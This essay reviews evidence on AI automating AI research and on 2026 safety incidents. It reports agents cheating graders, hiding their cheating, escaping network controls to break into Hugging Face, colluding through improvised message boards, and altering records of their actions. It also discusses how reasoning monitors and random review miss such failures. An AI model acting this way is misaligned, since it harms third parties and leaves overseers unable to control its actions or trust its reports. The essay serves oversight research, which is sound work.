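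Anthropic calculated this figure from its own Slack messages and documents, with its own models making the ratings. The figure also measures who does the work, not how much people contribute. If an AI writes a whole experiment and a supervisor notices that it tests the wrong thing, the AI has led the task, but the result would have been worthless without the supervisor.

OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring that difference. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every day of human labour by mid-August. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures are self-reported too. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The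 intervention figure also doesn't show whether people rescued the work or only answered a question.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with $3,000 of model use, computers for experiments and six days for each. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

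The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with no human help beyond logistical fixes, such as repairing a bug in the software that ran them. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

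Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. The results still fit OpenAI's figures, in that the agents were much better at individual steps than at managing the whole project.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. AI's contribution would then equal roughly 70% of the earlier pace. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI wasn't yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

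The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Surveys like this are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier one at Anthropic for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such gains accurately. Even if every answer were right, a lab whose employees write code 12 times as fast needn't progress 12 times as fast, because somebody still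 has to check the code and decide what to build.

### Checking it

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. If a project takes 80 hours to write and 20 to review, making the writing ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 28. Even if the writing were instant, the review would still take 20 hours. The company can speed up much more only by reviewing less carefully or letting AI do the reviewing.

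It now leaves most of the monitoring of its agents to AI. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor screened every action before it happened. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person, according to Mint. People therefore saw about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and an AI chose which ones. If the monitor misses a kind of misbehaviour altogether, reading those 50 transcripts more carefully won't reveal it.

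Mathematics offers the best chance of keeping people useful as checkers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a program can check, written in the formal language Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. This takes much less skill than finding the proof, and often less than following it, so people might keep doing it well after AI surpasses them at proving theorems. Results without formal proofs are harder for people to check. If a specialist needed a week for each of 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 14 years, and a model could write many more in the meantime.

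Most safety questions can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A program can verify that a theorem follows from its axioms, but nobody knows how to state "this system will not deceive its developers" as a theorem about a large neural network. People have to rely on judgement for such questions, and the experiments with weaker overseers suggest that their judgement becomes less useful as the capability gap widens. Once machines are better at everything, people lose their advantage in checking, but they can still check anything that comes with a simple enough test.

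AI reviewers may not be ready to replace human experts. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The agents also made poor use of the criticism. They usually added caveats instead of rethinking the research, and they gave too much weight to the one outside tool that had praised early drafts.

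### Choosing what to do

Choosing a goal involves both skill and preference. A researcher uses skill to judge that an experiment has reached a dead end, and an AI could be better at this. A town that decides to build a park instead of a car park is expressing a preference. An AI might predict the vote or explain the consequences better than any planner, but having a preference isn't a skill, so the AI can't be better at it than the residents.

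People still seemed to have an advantage in the skilled part of research in mid-2026. The agents that worked on the two unpublished papers began with hypotheses much like the original authors'. They abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests on data too limited to settle anything. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and their own reviewer considered the papers they wrote inadequate.

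Other evidence suggests this advantage is shrinking. In a test that gentic.news describes, Anthropic compared the next step its models chose in a research session with the step a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The figures are Anthropic's own, and picking one good step is easier than sticking to a good plan for a week.

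*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The task was to train a known fault, such as deception or flattery, out of small language models. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, which the study's researchers then carried out. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, could test one method after another for up to 48 hours.

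The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues reject a direct comparison because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. They also warn that the agents' score is too high because it comes from the best of roughly 150 attempts, against about four human ideas per fault. If all the methods were equally good and only random error separated their scores, the best of 150 would come out about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one.

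The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas didn't improve the results, so experienced researchers apparently had little to add about which method to try. But people had already chosen the faults, decided which tests counted as measuring them, and forbidden certain shortcuts. The agents still cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, in some cases by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded these runs. They prefer a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

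People outside AI companies also seem to choose their research questions largely without AI. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report on an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions, says that scientists spend about 7% of their time developing ideas and hypotheses, but only 4% of their sessions with Claude were for this work. Writing took up 16% of their time and 32% of the sessions. These differences may be due as much to what scientists enjoy doing as to what Claude does badly.

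OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. But according to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would set its own research questions. If AI were better than humans at everything, people would lose their advantage in choosing which questions to study, but someone would still need to say what the research is for.

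### Holding authority

Nobody loses authority just because a machine is better at thinking, since authority isn't a skill. A judge keeps the power to sentence even if every lawyer in the courtroom knows more law. People can give authority away or have it taken from them, but these are separate events that could happen before or after machines surpass humans in every way.

People can also keep authority over AI in name only. Suppose a committee must approve every new AI system, and an AI prepares its briefings. If the members can't tell a good briefing from a misleading one, they will approve whatever the AI recommends, and removing them would change nothing. To have real authority, they need some ability to check what the AI tells them, or a source of advice that doesn't depend on it.

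A decision to stop can matter even when the people making it don't understand the details, but it may achieve less than they expect. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. OpenAI reported that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. The company's managers had the authority to restrict Astra, but slowing research as a whole would have taken a different decision.

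### When to hand over safety work

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sees no need to hand safety work over to AI while people can still contribute meaningfully. He uses "handing over" to mean no longer relying on people to keep the work safe and good. Even after AI can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, people may still be able to evaluate the research or provide some trusted supervision.

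One objection to keeping people involved is that a company can't turn a large amount of computing power into a large amount of alignment research if a person has to approve every step. Carlsmith answers that the AI could carry on while people review its work and step in only when they find a problem. This avoids delay, but it is safe only if mistakes can still be fixed when the reviewers find them. The review comes too late if the AI has already used a faulty result to train its successor.

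Another objection is that the plan may obscure the main difficulty. Alignment research includes fitting all the pieces together into a workable plan, so an AI that did the whole job would have to be good at long-term planning, one of the abilities that make AI dangerous. Carlsmith is willing to assume that the AI could pursue long-term plans, but he doubts that judging such a plan requires pursuing a long-term goal, since someone could do it in five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy.

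If people hand over the work too early, the AI may do it badly or sabotage it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds the less obvious danger that, even without sabotage, the AI's research could look convincing but contain errors that neither it nor people detect. Researchers who knew they had failed to find a way to align the next system could stop, but with undetected errors they would go ahead, believing they had succeeded.

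Handing over too late also has drawbacks. If AI doubles the pace of capability research while safety research waits for human reviewers, each advance in capability gets half as much safety work as before. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety, as did about 12% of the portion that AI agents used themselves. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company calls these figures conservative because work that helps safety and capability equally is counted as capability work. Delay also gives less careful developers time to catch up, and reviewers who have fallen far behind may start to make the research worse, as people did in the experiments where the AI was better alone.

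Human review of the AI's safety conclusions is worth having only if it removes more risk than the delay adds. Suppose, as a rough example, that 5% of the conclusions are dangerously wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those, which lowers the risk from 5% to 3%. If review takes two months, and each month brings a 0.5% chance that another developer causes a disaster first, the delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so review is worth having. If only 1% of the conclusions are dangerously wrong, review removes just 0.4 points, which is less than the delay adds, and people should hand over to the AI.

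Review also stops being worthwhile when reviewers get worse. If 5% of the conclusions are still wrong but reviewers catch only a tenth of them, review removes 0.5 points of risk, which is again too little to justify the review. The two situations look almost the same to the reviewers, who see only the errors they catch. In 1,000 conclusions, the reviewers of the trustworthy AI find four serious errors and miss six, while the reviewers who can no longer follow the work find five and miss 45.

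A long run of reviews that find little wrong is a poor reason to hand over to the AI, because the reviewers may be missing errors. They could learn more by having someone plant 20 errors without telling them where. If the planted errors were as hard to spot as the AI's own, reviewers who catch 40% of the AI's errors would find about eight, and reviewers who catch 10% would find about two. Creating errors that hard to spot would take someone who understood the AI's work, so people would have to run this test while some of them still understood it.

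## Safety failures seen before AI is better at everything

If the safety problem stays the same once AI surpasses people at every skill, weaker systems should already show the failures that researchers predict for superhuman AI. The best-known predictions are that AI will pursue a measure of success instead of the real aim, exceed its authority, deceive its overseers, behave differently in tests, and cooperate with copies of itself. Researchers have documented all five in systems that are still worse than people at some things. Most of the evidence comes from the summer of 2026.

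### Chasing the score

Chasing the measure, or reward hacking, seems to be the most common of the five. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, looked for it in tests where a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string, and found that every model tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

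Training can make agents more likely to cheat. OpenAI describes an agent that had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the website didn't let it set one, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent. OpenAI also points out that people often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts count as cheating.

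In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for a way around the test.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer they hadn't earned. This belief led them to hide their cheating rather than stop. They spent days trying to fool the check, and broke into another company largely to learn how it worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI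 used no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting their answers.

### Going beyond the task

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 8 July, OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 of its machines and copied four private code repositories.

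OpenAI let two METR researchers and Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

Many of the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, including one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would mean manipulating a person. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

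After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the tests.

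The third case is in AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm. Out-Law adds that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

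The 8% of runs at AISI and the 0.004% at Anthropic aren't comparable, because AISI included failed attempts while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Both figures also come from tests where the model's task is to attack something, so neither measures how often a model would do this while booking a flight or writing a report.

### Cooperation among copies

OpenAI meant the agents in its tests to work alone, but in May they began leaving one another notes in a shared service that supplied them with software. In the first known note, an agent asked whether any other agent had a missing file. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training models to work together through an official tool. During one later training run, the rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those that passed on data, became much more frequent.

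By July, about 1,200 agents were using an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. An agent that was running out of time passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent became a kind of manager and at first issued perhaps a fifth of the assignments on the board. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn how the scorer worked, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

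METR believes the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done. The group was also clumsy. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan. Another accidentally posted instructions in someone else's name, and some agents then started signing their messages cryptographically.

These agents cooperated mainly because they all had to get past the same scorer, whereas the usual fear about copies is that they will share a goal that people oppose. METR used an AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 joined to help the group. So most of this cooperation didn't require loyalty among copies, although there was some.

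### Deception and readable reasoning

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering records of their own actions. About 7% managed it, though only in small trials of the technique. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found very little sign of attempts to fool people. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face, where an agent submitted a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" in its own incident.

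OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their actions but didn't seem to try to alter their written reasoning, where they openly discussed their deceptions. This made the investigation much easier. METR isn't sure why the agents discussed them openly. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they haven't learned to censor it. Developers might lose this source of evidence if they started penalizing models for revealing misconduct in their reasoning, which is the danger Hubinger saw in training away warning signs.

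At the time of the breach, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly during internal coding, not research tests. It says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and a monitor works best on failures its designers already know about.

AISI's study of cheating is less encouraging because the models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably report it when asked. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, they described their behavior as wrong less than half the time. An attack that takes days probably requires written planning, whereas a shortcut may require no planning. If more capable models can do more without writing anything down, monitors that read their reasoning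 will catch less, and this could happen long before AI is better than people at everything.

### Mistaking a test for reality, and reality for a test

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied how being in a test affects models' behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often included the possibility that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion made covert actions rarer. They couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

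Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake. They had reached real systems, and their behaviour depended on whether they realised it:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It carried on with the attack every time.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
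- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. It then realised that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic says this pattern fits the idea that more advanced models behave better, but warns against concluding much from three separate incidents. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked under a false belief that Anthropic had given them. That seems fair for much of what happened, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising the truth. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed. OpenAI judges its own models more harshly, describing their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

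The two mistakes make each other harder to fix. When a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the results look too good, so developers have a reason to make tests more realistic. But the more realistic the tests are, the more easily a model can mistake the real world for a test. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the model's task is to attack, so it does harm when it makes this second mistake.

### Who noticed, and when

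| Incident | First known activity | Discovery | Delay | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | About 26 May | Two weeks | A team at OpenAI noticed them |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | Up to two days, and nine days | Hugging Face's own defences, then an alert about unusual account activity at OpenAI |
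| Break-ins by Claude models | April | 24 July | About three months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI's agents | 25 July | 28 July | Three days | Unusual data transfers |

The victim of the largest attack noticed it before the company responsible did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when credentials its agents had collected turned out to match ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

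Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed the shared software service by overloading it. After finding that agents had taken control of the service, staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet realise that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

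This resembles Christiano's guess about how people might lose control, in which they see fairly obvious problems and institutions respond badly. The people who investigated on 27 June correctly worked out which test the activity came from and let it continue, so the agents didn't need to outwit them.

AISI acted much faster, starting its investigation within an hour of noticing the transfers, according to Cyber Daily. Anthropic's incidents lasted longest because nobody was looking for them, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. Random checks would have been unlikely to find them, since reading 1% of the 141,006 runs would have given staff only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six bad ones. At AISI, where 10 of 122 runs were bad, reading ten at random would have given about a 59% chance of finding at least one. When failures are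 rare, reviewers therefore need some way of choosing which runs to read, usually by using another AI.

When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. There were 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. If they averaged 1.5 million words, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them all. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. The AI analysts made mistakes that people took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that they lied but could not rule it out.

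METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have made fewer errors, but people were far too slow to do this work. In late 2025, Hubinger described help from another model as a way to save time on long transcripts. By the following summer, people couldn't have carried out an investigation like this in the time available without such help. They had come to depend on AI for part of their oversight while they were still better judges than the AI.

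### Early forms of one problem, or a poor guide to a later one

The incidents of 2026 can support the view that AI safety will remain the same kind of problem. All five failures happened before AI was better than humans at everything, and ordinary remedies seem to work on them. In OpenAI's early experiments, models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Anthropic thinks a clearer statement of which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. If more capable models fail in the same ways, developers can keep finding and correcting the failures. The incidents also fit Barak's expectation that misaligned systems would make visible mistakes.

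But they don't test the rest of his argument, which is that secretly hostile systems couldn't hide for years. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score and did little to hide from people. People noticed them because they crashed a service and used accounts in odd ways, and noticed AISI's agents because they moved unusual amounts of data. An AI that aimed to go unnoticed, and was good at it, would try to avoid leaving such traces. The attack on Hugging Face also ended partly by luck. For reasons METR doesn't know, many of the agents, including all eleven of the most important coordinators, had stopped running by early on 12 July, before Hugging Face locked the others out.

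The agents also had little to lose. An agent with an impossible task, or one that believed it had already spoiled its record, gained almost nothing by behaving well, so misbehaving was worth trying even if it was unlikely to work. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether a model with more to lose would wait until it was more likely to succeed.

People could also recover from everything that happened. Hugging Face couldn't undo the copying of its code, but it replaced its credentials and shut the agents out, and OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack. After a failed critical try, nobody would be able to shut the AI out or lock it away. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

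If the first view is right, the fixes developers made after July should keep working as models improve, and people should see fewer incidents. They might also see fewer if models learned which kinds of misbehaviour attract attention. If AISI repeated its test and found unsanctioned action in 1% of runs instead of 8%, the models might be misbehaving an eighth as often, or AISI might be catching an eighth as much of the same amount of misbehaviour. AISI could help distinguish between these explanations by mixing in some runs from Hubinger's deliberately misaligned models and counting how many its monitors caught.

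## Where researchers, developers and governments draw their lines

Companies and governments have to decide in advance when to test an AI system more closely, restrict it or stop building it. Their choices are imperfect evidence of where informed people expect the safety problem to change, since companies also have commercial reasons to prefer lines they haven't reached.

### Plans that assume gradual progress

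OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) now treats the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

The right kind of caution depends on whether AGI arrives all at once or gradually. If it arrives all at once, developers can only practice for it, by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. If progress is gradual, developers learn most about making the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what goes wrong, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

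Iterative deployment works only if people can see what went wrong, recover from it and apply the lesson to the next model. OpenAI accepts that findings from earlier models are useful but not definitive. It says it may have to limit some future models to trusted users, or release tools that an AI has built instead of the AI itself. It also believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but says this is "not yet proven".

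In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI asks what OpenAI means by "continuous" and wants the company to take responsibility for proving its assumptions. The blogger thezvi objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that important phase changes between models could make earlier precautions stop working. The record of earlier releases would then be falsely reassuring, because it would include only cases where the precautions still worked.

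In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that nothing in current methods would stop AI at human level. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between AI and human capabilities widens, so they plan to have AI systems help people supervise.

They also assume that general capability won't jump much as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets them test their methods on each generation of models and find mistaken assumptions as they appear. They can also plan for the next few steps up in scale without protecting against arbitrarily capable AI. If a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have missed some major problem.

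In this kind of continuity, capability rises smoothly with inputs, but not necessarily with time. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about elevenfold a year. A developer who tested its safety methods at every tenfold increase would have about 11 months between rounds. If AI sped up progress tenfold, the developer would have about five weeks. Capability would still rise as smoothly with inputs, but a team that needed two months to find and fix a flaw would fall behind. Shah and colleagues might then let AI do more of the safety work, which makes their plan depend on handing over that work at the right time.

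Their plan also assumes that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way. If this approach stalls, the plan becomes much less useful, but the danger also shrinks. If a different approach replaces it, much of the plan would no longer be appropriate. The sharp left turn seems most likely in this second case.

The plan by Shah and colleagues covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves novel risks from superintelligence to future work, so they don't claim their methods will work on AI that is smarter than humans in every way. Leaving those risks for later makes sense if progress is continuous, since there will be time to study them.

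### Thresholds for particular abilities

In their safety frameworks, developers draw lines based on whether a model can do particular dangerous things, not whether it is better than people at everything. Researchers at Google DeepMind work out which abilities would let someone cause severe harm, choose tests as proxies for those abilities, and decide what score should trigger protections. The company can argue that a model scoring below that threshold is safe because it is unable to do the harm. If a model scores above it, the company has to show that the protections work, for example by paying people to try to get around them.

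OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI's ability to improve itself, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber attacks, as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber attacks.

In August, OpenAI wasn't yet sure that Astra had reached the Critical level but could no longer rule it out, so it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. When it released Astra, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

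A model can reach one threshold while staying below another, which fits the view that dangerous abilities arrive one at a time. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't reached the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Some of the longest pauses of 2026 followed misbehaviour rather than a test score. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got past an internet filter during training, OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1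 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

A company that tracks only its models' capabilities may miss the reason it eventually has to stop. It may also change its rules as it approaches a limit. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

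### AI that builds AI

Many developers now worry most about AI's ability to do AI research. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the one behind that attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Neither danger requires AI that is better than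 people at everything.

Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show much more of what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the best time to slow down is once models have begun to show the important failures but while people can still survive them.

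The comparison with bacteria is also hard to reconcile with the idea that each system is a good guide to the next. By Amodei's account, researchers learned little from the models of 2023 about problems that appeared only three years later, even though capability rose fairly steadily in between.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also puts the turning point at automated AI research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to GovAI's summary of the same name, so many automated researchers could then run at once that years of progress might take months or less.

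People might have little or no oversight of that research, which could produce superintelligent systems that irreversibly escape control. In this account, superintelligence results from the turning point, so anyone who waited until AI was smarter than humans in every way would probably act too late. Fast progress could also turn a small lead into a decisive one, and even the prospect of such a lead could provoke a war.

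The researchers consider an intelligence explosion possible but not certain. They accept that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They want governments to place auditors inside companies now, and to prepare limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and ways to shut down dangerous experiments.

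Christiano has also become more worried about the near future. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." This is consistent with his case for smooth progress, since he always thought a smooth takeoff could be fast. It also shows that someone can expect no jump in capability and still think the danger could come well before AI is better than people at everything.

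### How much a waiting period would slow AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommends developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay.

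The wait before a new model can work on its successor matters little while each generation takes months to build, but it would matter more if AI sped up the process. In Christiano's example, each doubling of AI's efficiency takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit in a finite time. If each doubling required a new model, a 14-day wait would limit them to 26 a year, however fast the AI worked, and a 90-day wait would limit them to about four. Even so, 26 doublings would multiply efficiency by about 67 million.

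Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop rather than slow down. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. A 14-day wait for each one would add 12 weeks in all, and a 90-day wait about a year and a half.

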